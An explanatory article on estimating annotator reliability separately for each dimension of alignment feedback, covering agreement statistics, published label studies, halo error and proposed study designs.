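# Modeling annotator reliability separately for each dimension of alignment feedback

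## What annotators judge and what makes a label reliable

Companies that build large language models train them partly on judgments of the models' responses. An annotator reads a response, decides whether it is good or which of two responses is better, and records the decision as a label. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the sort of response that received good labels. The annotator may be a paid worker, an expert, or another language model that does the same job more cheaply. Each quality the annotator judges is called a dimension, such as whether the response helps the user, could do harm, or sticks to the document the user supplied.

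An annotator who is reliable on one dimension may not be reliable on another. A hurried nurse may catch a dangerous dose but miss an invented sentence in a summary, while a patient proofreader may do the opposite. Modeling reliability by dimension means estimating how often each annotator's labels are right on each dimension, and weighting the labels accordingly. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how the labels are produced and used.

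### From one label to a trained model

Suppose a user pastes in a 1998 encyclopedia entry on the solar system, which counts Pluto among nine planets, and asks for a two-sentence summary. The model produces two responses. Response A is crisp and says that there are eight planets and that Pluto is a dwarf planet. Response B is clumsy but reports nine planets, as the entry does. An annotator reads the prompt, compares the responses, and picks A. The dataset records only the prompt, the two responses, and which one the annotator chose.

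Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many thousands of such records to change the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train a reward model on them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model refitted to output a single number, the score of a response. Finally, they have the language model write new responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) makes explicit a further step. When several annotators have judged the same responses, someone has to merge their answers before they are used to train the reward model.

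A single choice of A over B has almost no effect on training. But if annotators regularly choose the polished summary that updates its source's information without saying so, the reward model will score such summaries highly, and the language model will gradually write more of them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model on the same labeled pairs without a separate reward model. Preference training is only one part of what developers now do after a model's initial training. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

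The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians first used for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two responses, $r(x,A)$ is the reward model's score for $A$ as a response to $x$, and $e$ is about 2.718. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$. This probability is one half when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when $A$ scores one point higher than $B$, and about 0.88 when $A$ scores two points higher. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

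Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. If the model already scores A two points above B, the loss is 0.13 for a label favoring A and 2.13 for a label favoring B. The surprising label therefore changes the scores much more, whether the annotator noticed something others missed or clicked the wrong button.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give assumptions that would justify the formula: each response has a fixed true value, each annotator sees that value through a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses always follows the same standard logistic distribution. The formula has no term for the annotator or the dimension, so it assigns the same amount of noise to careful and careless annotators.

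### Helpfulness, harmlessness and faithfulness

The most influential list of dimensions is "helpful, honest and harmless", from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarizes a helpful assistant as one that answers harmless questions concisely and efficiently, asks relevant follow-up questions and redirects ill-informed requests, and a harmless assistant as one that doesn't cause offence or give dangerous assistance. Honesty is harder to label because nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so developers tend to substitute something an annotator can check.

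One such substitute is faithfulness, which is whether a response agrees with the source or request it was given. Factuality, by contrast, is whether a response is true about the world. Response A above is helpful, harmless and factual, but it is unfaithful because the entry says nine planets. Response B is faithful but false by today's classification. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of summarization errors, gives a simpler example. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless is true but still counts as a hallucination.

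Dataset labels often conflate faithfulness and factuality. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that some researchers check "factuality" against world knowledge and others check it against the source text, which makes it the same as faithfulness. Annotator instructions can also conflate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, includes the guidelines its labelers used for final evaluations. Under "truthful", they call for both a summary that uses only information from its input and a response that doesn't state clear falsehoods about the world. Response A breaks the first rule and Response B breaks the second, so an annotator who follows the guidelines exactly has no right answer for that pair. A "truthfulness" label collected this way mixes the skill of comparing a text closely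 with its source and the skill of knowing or looking up the facts.

The other two dimensions also overlap. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* points out that if harm includes any failure to do what is in a person's best interest, helpfulness and harmlessness become one criterion. One could also fairly object that response A doesn't help a historian who wanted to know what people read in 1998. Separate reliability estimates require definitions narrow enough that an annotator could be right on one dimension and wrong on the other.

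### Two kinds of pooling

Pooling across annotators merges several people's labels on the same question. If three of five annotators call a response harmful, for example, the dataset keeps "harmful". If it also drops the annotators' identifiers, nobody can later check which annotators tend to be right. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a case in which one annotator had labeled only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of the apparent disagreement was associated with the missing labels. Without identifiers, the merged data would have shown low agreement but not this explanation for it.

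Pooling across dimensions merges judgments of different qualities, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, into one verdict. This can happen at two points, one of which is when a labeler ranks responses. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt from best to worst, so each labeler decided how to combine the qualities. They also ticked boxes for problems such as hallucination and harmful advice, but the reward model trained on the rankings. The instructions for training data put helpfulness first, while those for the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same labeler could therefore rank the same two responses in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions, even if their ability to judge each quality stayed the same.

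Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) combined helpfulness and harmlessness after labeling. Its crowdworkers chose the more helpful response in one set of conversations and the more harmful response in another, giving about 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons in the core dataset. The researchers then trained preference models on the mixture. Because the data shows which question each worker answered, the two kinds of judgment can still be separated, which would be impossible if each labeler had weighed both in a single choice.

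Pooling an annotator's accuracy across dimensions can hide how much it differs from one dimension to another. An annotator who gets 95 of 100 harmlessness labels and 60 of 100 faithfulness labels right has a pooled accuracy of 77.5 percent, which doesn't reflect their accuracy on either dimension. A colleague with the two figures reversed would have the same pooled accuracy.

### Why annotators disagree

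Low agreement has at least three causes, which need different remedies. The first is careless or incompetent labeling, where the annotator doesn't read to the end, misunderstands the instructions, or lacks the knowledge to answer the question. The natural remedy is to train annotators better or give that person's labels less weight.

Hard items produce disagreement even among good annotators. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement between labelers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent, especially on pairs of similar outputs. The researchers matched their contractors' choices only 38 percent of the time when judging sentiment and 46 percent when judging summaries, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Sometimes an item lacks the information needed to answer, so even a skilled annotator could not label it reliably.

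Annotators may also apply different standards. One takes "truthful" to mean true to the encyclopedia entry, another takes it to mean true of the solar system, and each applies that reading consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators may hold the same values and still read words like "helpful" and "harmless" differently. In other cases, their values differ. Whether either annotator is then mistaken, and which one, depends on the role annotators are meant to play, and Coyne shows that developers hold competing views of that role.

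In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make finer distinctions, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers. They distinguish between unclear instructions, items that lack necessary information, and judgments that depend on personal values. These distinctions can affect whether annotators get paid. They cite a study in which annotation managers treated low agreement across whole batches as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although the task was the more likely cause of disagreement on that scale.

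A single disagreement rarely reveals its cause, but asking the same person twice helps a little. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a finding that annotators contradict their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. Different standards between people cannot explain this, so unless each person's standards change over time, a fair amount of disagreement must come from inattention or difficulty.

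### Agreement, raw and corrected for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to compute and easy to misread when one label is rare, as "harmful" usually is. In this invented example two annotators each check 200 responses for harm:

| | Annotator 2: harmful | Annotator 2: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotator 1: harmful | 2 | 6 | 8 |
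| Annotator 1: harmless | 6 | 186 | 192 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

They agree on 188 of 200 responses, or 94 percent. Yet at least one of them flagged 14 responses, and they agreed on only two of those. Cohen's kappa tries to register this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each annotator handed out labels at their usual rates without looking at the responses. Each calls 4 percent of responses harmful, so $p_e = 0.04^2 + 0.96^2 = 0.923$, and $\kappa = (0.94 - 0.923)/(1 - 0.923)$, about 0.22. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

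If annotator 2 instead marked everything harmless without reading it, raw agreement with annotator 1 would rise to 96 percent, but kappa would fall to exactly 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of 0 for subsets of its data in which one annotator always chose the dominant label.

Researchers disagree about what a low kappa means in such cases. *Move Fast and Mend Things* treats its kappa values as deflated by the skew and relies on raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 is about 0.94 for the table above. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compared how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fail at recommending products, found 95.1 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.29, and judged the kappa the less misleading figure. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) recounts the long-standing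 dispute. Gwet objects to estimating chance agreement from all the ratings, as though annotators had made every one at random, while Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to reach when nearly all the cases are alike. Kraemer's point seems stronger for harm labels, since the rare cases are the reason for collecting them. The table's four cells are more informative than raw agreement, kappa or AC1.

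Skew also makes kappa misleading for comparisons between dimensions. Suppose the same two annotators label 200 responses as helpful or unhelpful, split evenly, and again disagree on 12. Raw agreement is still 94 percent, but kappa is now 0.88 instead of 0.22. That difference doesn't mean the pair is four times as reliable on helpfulness.

When annotators choose between two responses in random order, chance agreement is close to one half and correcting for it is simple. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.45, ignoring ties. In Anthropic's project, crowdworkers and researchers agreed on about 63 percent of choices, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.26.

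None of these figures measures accuracy. If each item has one right label, every disagreement in the table contains one mistake, so the two annotators made at least 12 between them. The table sets no upper limit on their mistakes, because any number of the 186 responses that both passed could be harmful. Harvey and colleagues list ways that annotators can make the same mistake, including when they all misread the concept or vague instructions in the same way. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, were told that lying isn't helpful, but the researchers did not expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Two annotators who never click such a link will agree on the same wrong label.

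Measuring annotators' accuracy requires more than checking whether they agree. One option is to use gold items, whose correct labels were determined separately. Another is to use a statistical model such as the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, assuming that annotators make mistakes independently of one another.

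## Whether an annotator's competence changes with the dimension

Separate reliability estimates for each dimension are useful when annotators' standing relative to one another changes between dimensions, so that the most reliable annotator on harmlessness is not the most reliable on faithfulness. Statisticians call this an annotator-by-dimension interaction. It is easy to show that annotators make more mistakes on some dimensions than on others, but that alone doesn't justify separate estimates. If faithfulness is just harder to judge than harmlessness, everyone's accuracy drops and the best annotator on one is still the best on the other.

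### Difficulty and interaction

Take the nurse and the proofreader again, with invented accuracies, two possible labels per item, and mistakes that are independent of each other:

| | Harmlessness | Faithfulness, if it is only harder | Faithfulness, with an interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nurse's accuracy | 95% | 80% | 70% |
| Proofreader's accuracy | 85% | 70% | 80% |
| Expected agreement | 81.5% | 62% | 62% |

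If faithfulness is simply harder than harmlessness for both annotators to judge, the nurse is right in 77 percent of their disputes about harmlessness and 63 percent of those about faithfulness. With an interaction between annotator and dimension, the proofreader is right in 63 percent of their disputes about faithfulness, so always siding with the nurse gives the wrong label in most of them.

Agreement on faithfulness is 62 percent in both cases, since two annotators who swap accuracies still agree equally often. Most datasets publish agreement by dimension. It can suggest that a dimension is harder or more loosely defined, but it can't show whether the annotators' ranking by accuracy changes from one dimension to another.

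Annotator and dimension can interact even when the annotators' ranking stays the same. Suppose a group of annotators have accuracies between 97 and 99 percent at spotting refusals and between 60 and 90 percent at spotting factual errors, with the same ranking on both. The standard weight for an independent annotator's vote is the logarithm of the odds that it is right, so the best annotator's vote should count 1.3 times as much as the worst's on refusals and 5.4 times as much on factual errors. A plain majority vote therefore loses little accuracy on refusals but may lose a lot on factual errors.

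### Agreement by dimension

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers label pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The workers marked each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. When workers gave a single overall preference instead, agreement fell to 61.65 percent. Researchers inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90 percent of the separate labels, but fewer than 80 percent of the single preferences.

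That fall probably has little to do with skill. When workers give a single preference, each has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and they will differ. The result is a good reason to ask about helpfulness and safety separately. It is very weak evidence about which is harder to judge, because the gap between them is only 2.5 points and is reported without a margin of error.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports a much wider gap in the opposite direction. Its student annotators agreed 70 percent of the time on helpfulness and 86 percent on harmlessness. They had to choose one response from each pair, so a rare label can't explain the gap.

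The reversal most likely comes from the choice of pairs. Judging harmlessness is easier when one response is a refusal and the other a bomb recipe than when both are refusals that differ in tact. In a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-4's agreement with human annotators on harmlessness differed by 11 points between two sets of pairs. Agreement was 89.1 percent on pairs from RewardBench, an older benchmark that treats harmlessness as a matter of refusing or not, and 78.0 percent on their own pairs, which include two harmless responses of different quality. On helpfulness, agreement was nearly equal on the two benchmarks, at 74.8 and 75.4 percent.

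Other differences between the two studies could matter. The students had a list of features to consider for each prompt. Dai and colleagues' workers sometimes had to rank two unsafe responses, which many people would find both strange and hard.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, a dataset that NVIDIA released for training reward models, used about 1,000 annotators. At least three of them scored each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The table gives quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large differences in score more than small ones:

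| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Part of the rise in agreement is real, because Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines for awkward cases such as unclear prompts, but part is an artifact of selection. When the first three annotators differed widely on helpfulness, they added two more and kept only the three annotations that agreed most. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three would give the same answer, so the three labels kept would agree perfectly.

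The vendor also removed annotators who regularly disagreed with the others, and the researchers then dropped samples whose helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart. In total, about half of all annotations were removed. The last filter used only helpfulness ratings, and it raised kappa by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Kappa for correctness rose too because correctness scores correlate with helpfulness scores at 0.943, so annotators may not have judged the two entirely separately.

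The first row is therefore the better guide to difficulty, but an imperfect one. Coherence comes last partly because nearly every response was coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4 in the released data, and that kind of skew lowers kappa. The dataset is also poorly suited to detecting an interaction between annotator and dimension, since its annotators rarely rated the same items.

Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't produced a stable order either. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had three trained annotators rate each of 5,364 responses on six dimensions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for any number of annotators. Alpha averaged 0.28 and was highest for helpfulness and completeness, at 0.47. They also compared the ratings with those a more expert team had given to 210 of the responses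 (the gold items), which is a rarer and more useful check. Accuracy was above 84 percent on every dimension and averaged 91 percent.

The same annotators therefore score poorly on alpha but well on accuracy. Skew probably explains much of the difference. All three annotators agreed 81 percent of the time, but alpha, like kappa, comes out low when most responses deserve the same score. The published figures average over the annotators, so neither measure can be used to assess individuals.

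*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a method for making cautious models more helpful, reports a comparison in which three crowdworkers judged each of 50 pairs of responses. A language model's verdict matched the workers' majority on 75.5 percent of pairs for helpfulness and 81.6 percent for harmlessness. These figures are easy to misread because they measure a model's agreement with people. For agreement among the workers themselves, the paper gives a kappa of 0.48 on helpfulness and no figure on harmlessness. The gap between the two percentages amounts to about three of the 50 pairs. The model also called nearly every harmlessness comparison a tie, so it could score well wherever the workers saw no difference either.

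*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of dimensions. In the study, 124 crowdworkers read conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and rated them on 18 dimensions from the point of view of the person seeking recommendations. Alpha ranged from 0.28 for the accuracy of the recommendations down to 0.14 for humanness. Averaging about five raters gave an estimated reliability of 0.69 for accuracy and 0.41 for humanness. Many of the ratings moved together with a general impression of the conversation, so the figures don't measure a separate skill for each dimension.

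Müller and colleagues' main model splits each rating into conversation quality, rater strictness, and noise. It has no term for a rater who judges accuracy well but humanness poorly. A simpler model in the same study estimates single-rater reliability at zero on 17 of the 18 dimensions, which they attribute to differences in strictness. But the main model's reliability formula also counts strictness as noise, and it gives 0.12 to 0.30, so the zeros seem more likely to come from a problem in fitting the simpler model.

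Agreement on harmlessness can differ between tasks within a single project. In *DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, four annotators reached an alpha of 0.632 on how harmful the prompts were. Kappa averaged only 0.31 on whether responses were harmful or safe, and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. Alpha and kappa aren't interchangeable, but the contrast is a reason not to apply an agreement figure from one task to another just because the dimension has the same name.

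### What a crowd can miss together

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, went beyond measuring agreement and checked crowdworkers' labels for mistakes. They collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. One group of workers marked whether each response contained any of ten kinds of error, and a separate group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. The kinds of error included factual errors, which the instructions defined as statements that are untrue regardless of the request, and inconsistency with the request, which is a failure of faithfulness.

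Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factuality to 0.94 for refusal. This difference is to be expected, because a refusal is obvious at a glance, while a factual error may take a search to find. The instructions asked workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

The researchers also slipped in responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These should lose marks for relevance and faithfulness but not for factuality, because a correct recipe is still correct when the user asked about something else. Workers rated the mismatched response lower more than 97 percent of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly didn't mark it down for repetition, refusal or formatting, but they more often marked mismatched responses as false and more often as self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed a bad first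 impression and then found faults to fit it, which is known as halo error. Factuality labels that partly reflect relevance are a poor measure of how well an annotator judges factuality.

In a further experiment, hidden instructions made the models write in different styles, including a cautious tone and an assertive one. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 of these responses, and the researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, the shares of responses with an error were:

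| Tone | Factuality, crowd | Factuality, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Even if every factual error the crowd marked was real, the crowd caught at most about one in five errors in ordinary responses and one in eleven in assertive ones. As the tone became more confident, the crowd found fewer errors and the researchers found more. The cautious responses may have contained fewer errors, since they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

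The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. The 300 responses cover five styles, so each of the researchers' percentages is based on about 60 responses at most. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own ratings aren't strictly unbiased. But the gaps of 16 and 22 points on factuality are too large to attribute to a small sample.

These results concern the crowd as a whole, so they are evidence of difficulty, not of an interaction between annotator and dimension. They also show a limit of reliability weights, because if nearly all the workers believe confident sentences, there is no better worker to weight more heavily. The remedy is to find other annotators, or to give the same ones more time and a reason to look things up.

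Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors towards zero, to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusal had the largest effect. Factuality and inconsistency had much smaller effects, and four of the ten error types had none, though each of those four appeared in fewer than 1 percent of responses. The small effect of factuality may understate how much people care about truth. The regression relied on the crowd's own error marks, and a predictor that misses most of the errors will get too small a weight. Raters also can't penalize a mistake they don't notice. Either way, an overall score contains little information about factuality. It contains more about tone, since overall quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68 in the experiment with varied styles.

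### Whether annotators change places

There is much less evidence about individual annotators, and the clearest illustration comes from outside alignment. In *AI2D-RST*, Hiippala, Alikhani and colleagues (2019) had five students of English analyze school science diagrams in four layers. These were grouping (which elements belong together visually), macro-grouping (the larger pattern they form, such as a cycle or a network), connectivity (what the arrows and lines join) and discourse structure (how the parts relate in meaning).

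The researchers estimated each student's reliability with MACE, a statistical model that assumes annotators sometimes answer in earnest and sometimes guess. It works from the labels alone, without gold items:

| Layer (number of items) | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grouping (256) | 0.913 | 0.938 | 0.904 | 0.960 | 0.943 |
| Macro-grouping (119) | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.935 | 0.857 | 0.895 |
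| Connectivity (239) | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.953 | 0.936 | 0.963 |
| Discourse structure (227) | 0.845 | 0.870 | 0.891 | 0.802 | 0.925 |

Annotator 4 has the highest score on grouping, 0.960, and the lowest on discourse structure, 0.802. Annotator 3 is last on grouping and second on discourse structure. Weights based on the grouping scores would therefore favor annotator 4 over annotator 3 on discourse structure, where annotator 3 scores higher. Annotator 5, however, is first or second on every layer and so seems to be generally competent.

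Differences between the layers account for 54 percent of the variation among these 20 figures, and differences between the annotators' averages account for 14 percent. The remaining 32 percent combines interaction and noise, and Hiippala and colleagues give no error bars that would help to separate them. The rank correlation between grouping and discourse structure is −0.30, but with five people the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.8, which is compatible with almost any relationship between the two skills. The students also discussed examples with one another while the annotation scheme was being developed, so their mistakes may not be independent, although MACE assumes they are.

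An older crowdsourcing experiment gives mixed evidence on whether competence is general. Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, tried using the same entry test for different tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers who faced a difficult test were more accurate on both the easy task and the hard one. General competence would produce this result, although a difficult test may also just deter careless workers. However, workers with the platform's Masters Qualification did better on the easy task and worse than the tested workers on the hard one, so the ranking of the two groups seems to have reversed. Both tasks came from the same domain and differed only in difficulty, so they are weak evidence about whether competence differs between dimensions such as harmlessness and faithfulness.

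*Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes bias as a property of "the annotator-criterion interaction". Its measurements come from a panel of language models, in which no pair agreed consistently across nine criteria. For human annotators, it gives only the example that someone with a legal background may apply compliance criteria more strictly than someone from marketing. That is plausible, but strictness is different from competence. The four annotators in *DisaBench* had median harm ratings that ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm almost identically. Different rating thresholds would explain this, even if no annotator was better than the others at recognizing harm.

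No published study appears to have measured the same people's accuracy on helpfulness, harmlessness and faithfulness and reported how the three correlate. The closest figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested reward models. Among ten leading models, ranks on helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at −0.57, but choosing models for their high overall scores tends to create a negative correlation by itself. The idea that human annotators have distinct profiles is still an assumption, though a reasonable one, since spotting a dangerous dose and spotting an invented sentence require different knowledge.

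### A study that would settle it

The study needs a fully crossed design, in which every annotator labels the same items on every dimension. Otherwise an annotator who happened to receive harder items would look less competent. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of how people rate emojis chosen by language models, all three annotators rated the same material, so the analysis could separate the sources of random variation. Annotator identity accounted for 29.1 percent of that variation, the pairing of annotator and item for 22.9 percent, and item difficulty for 7.3 percent. Removing one annotator changed which model ranked first in two of the three cases. A study of alignment labels would also need to include dimension as a factor and use many more than three annotators.

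Suppose 60 annotators label 200 gold items on each dimension. The researchers compute each person's accuracy on each dimension, then correlate the accuracies across people, for example helpfulness with faithfulness. A correlation near 1 would mean that the same people are good at both. The raw figure will be too low, however, because each accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of items, and noise in either estimate pulls the correlation towards zero. The usual correction is:

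$$\hat\rho_{dd'} = \frac{r_{dd'}}{\sqrt{R_d\,R_{d'}}} \qquad R_d = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\hat p_{jd}(1-\hat p_{jd})/(n_d-1)}{s_d^2}$$

Here $r_{dd'}$ is the raw correlation between dimensions $d$ and $d'$, $\hat p_{jd}$ is annotator $j$'s measured accuracy on dimension $d$, $J$ is the number of annotators, $n_d$ is the number of gold items, and $s_d^2$ is the variance of the measured accuracies across annotators. The fraction on the right estimates the share of that variance due to sampling noise, so $R_d$ estimates the share due to real differences between annotators.

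Without the correction, an analysis could find an interaction between annotator and dimension where none exists. Suppose true accuracies average 80 percent on each of two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and are perfectly correlated across the two. With 20 gold items per dimension, $R_d$ and the expected raw correlation are both about 0.45, so competence would seem to vary widely by dimension even though each annotator is equally accurate on both. With 200 items per dimension, the expected raw correlation is 0.89.

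Researchers can also overestimate the correlation if annotators judge both dimensions on the same responses, because someone who skims a response may get both labels wrong. They can avoid this by measuring each annotator's helpfulness accuracy on one half of the responses and faithfulness accuracy on the other half.

The number of people matters as much as the number of items. With 60 annotators and 200 items per dimension, a corrected correlation of 0.7 would have a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.85. This would rule out identical rankings but leave the size of the difference uncertain. The annotators should also resemble the pool that will do the real labeling, because a group of similar students may vary too little for any correlation to show.

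A correlation can miss the case where annotators keep their order but the gaps between them widen. A model of each individual answer can pick that up as well:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{annotator } j \text{ is right on item } i, \text{ dimension } d)}{P(\text{annotator } j \text{ is wrong on it})} = \mu_d + \theta_j + \gamma_{jd} + b_{id}$$

In this model, $\mu_d$ is how easy the dimension is for everyone, $\theta_j$ is the annotator's general ability, $\gamma_{jd}$ is how far the annotator's ability on this dimension departs from that general ability, and $b_{id}$ is how easy the item is on this dimension. The spread of the $\gamma_{jd}$ terms measures the interaction between annotator and dimension. If that spread is tiny compared with the spread of $\theta_j$, one reliability figure per annotator is enough. If the two spreads are similar, ranking annotators by pooled reliability will often put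 the wrong person first for a given dimension.

The hardest part would be creating gold items for helpfulness, because experts can reasonably disagree about which of two responses helps more. They can also disagree about harmlessness in borderline cases, but reading the source can settle many faithfulness questions. It would take less work to start by breaking down existing gold results by annotator. Spiliopoulou and colleagues already have 210 gold responses, trained annotators, and six dimensions that include helpfulness and faithfulness. If their records identify who gave each rating, and enough of those people rated the gold responses, they could produce a first estimate without collecting new labels.

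## Collecting labels so that each dimension can be assessed separately

A project that wants to estimate each annotator's reliability on each dimension has to plan for it before collecting labels. If annotators judge several dimensions together and a vendor merges the results, the project can't make those estimates afterwards. The most consequential decision is whether annotators judge one dimension per task or all of them together.

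### Halo error

Halo error occurs when an impression of one dimension, or of the whole response, shifts the ratings on other dimensions. Psychologists have studied it since at least 1920. It is the most likely reason that workers in Hosking and colleagues' study found extra factual errors in mismatched responses.

Suppose the nurse gets 95 percent of harmlessness labels and 70 percent of faithfulness labels right when she answers one question at a time. When she answers both together, she bases half of her labels on a general impression, which is right 75 percent of the time on either dimension. Her accuracy becomes 85 percent on harmlessness and 72.5 percent on faithfulness, so the gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 12.5. A project that asks both questions together should use these figures, because they are correct for the labels it collects. But they understate how accurate she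 would be on harmlessness if that were the only question.

When an annotator rates two dimensions of a response in one sitting, her errors tend to coincide. A misleadingly good impression can make both labels wrong, so the pair contains less information than two labels from separate sittings. If the errors in $n$ ratings all correlate at $\rho$, the ratings provide as much evidence of an annotator's general accuracy as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five ratings are equivalent to about 1.7. Worse, the same response may mislead several annotators into agreeing on the wrong labels, and any method based on agreement will then overestimate their reliability.

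### Ito and Kashima's experiment

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, compared ratings collected one criterion per task with ratings collected on all criteria in the same task. Crowdworkers wrote 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for a job application. Workers then rated each text from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. The combined tasks presented these five criteria in shuffled order. For each criterion, each text received 100 ratings from the single-criterion tasks and 74 (reviews) or 100 (profiles) from the combined tasks.

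| | Reviews, separate | Reviews, together | Profiles, separate | Profiles, together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean rating | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Variance across criteria | 0.538 | 0.338 | 0.558 | 0.404 |
| Variance across texts | 0.947 | 0.744 | 1.019 | 0.907 |

The middle row shows how much one worker's ratings of one text vary across criteria. Rating everything together left the mean almost unchanged but cut this variance by 37 percent for reviews and 28 percent for profiles. Workers also avoided extreme scores more often, which would lower any variance, but this can't fully explain the drop because the variance across texts fell by only 21 percent for reviews and 11 percent for profiles.

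Some of the difference may have a cause other than the halo effect. The single-criterion tasks appeared on different days, so a worker's mood or reading of a text could change between criteria and add variance to the separate ratings. This hardly matters for reliability estimates, because ratings from one sitting share an error whether an impression or a mood causes it.

Ito and Kashima then tried to correct the bias statistically. Their base model treats worker $j$'s rating of text $i$ on criterion $m$ as a draw from a normal distribution:

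$$x_{ij}^{(m)} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(t_i + q_i^{(m)} + b_j + c^{(m)},\; r_i^{(m)} + w_j^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the text's general quality, $q_i^{(m)}$ is how far its quality on this criterion differs from $t_i$, $b_j$ is the worker's leniency, and $c^{(m)}$ is the leniency workers in general show on this criterion. The second part, the variance, is the sum of noise due to the text, $r_i^{(m)}$, and noise due to the worker, $w_j^{(m)}$.

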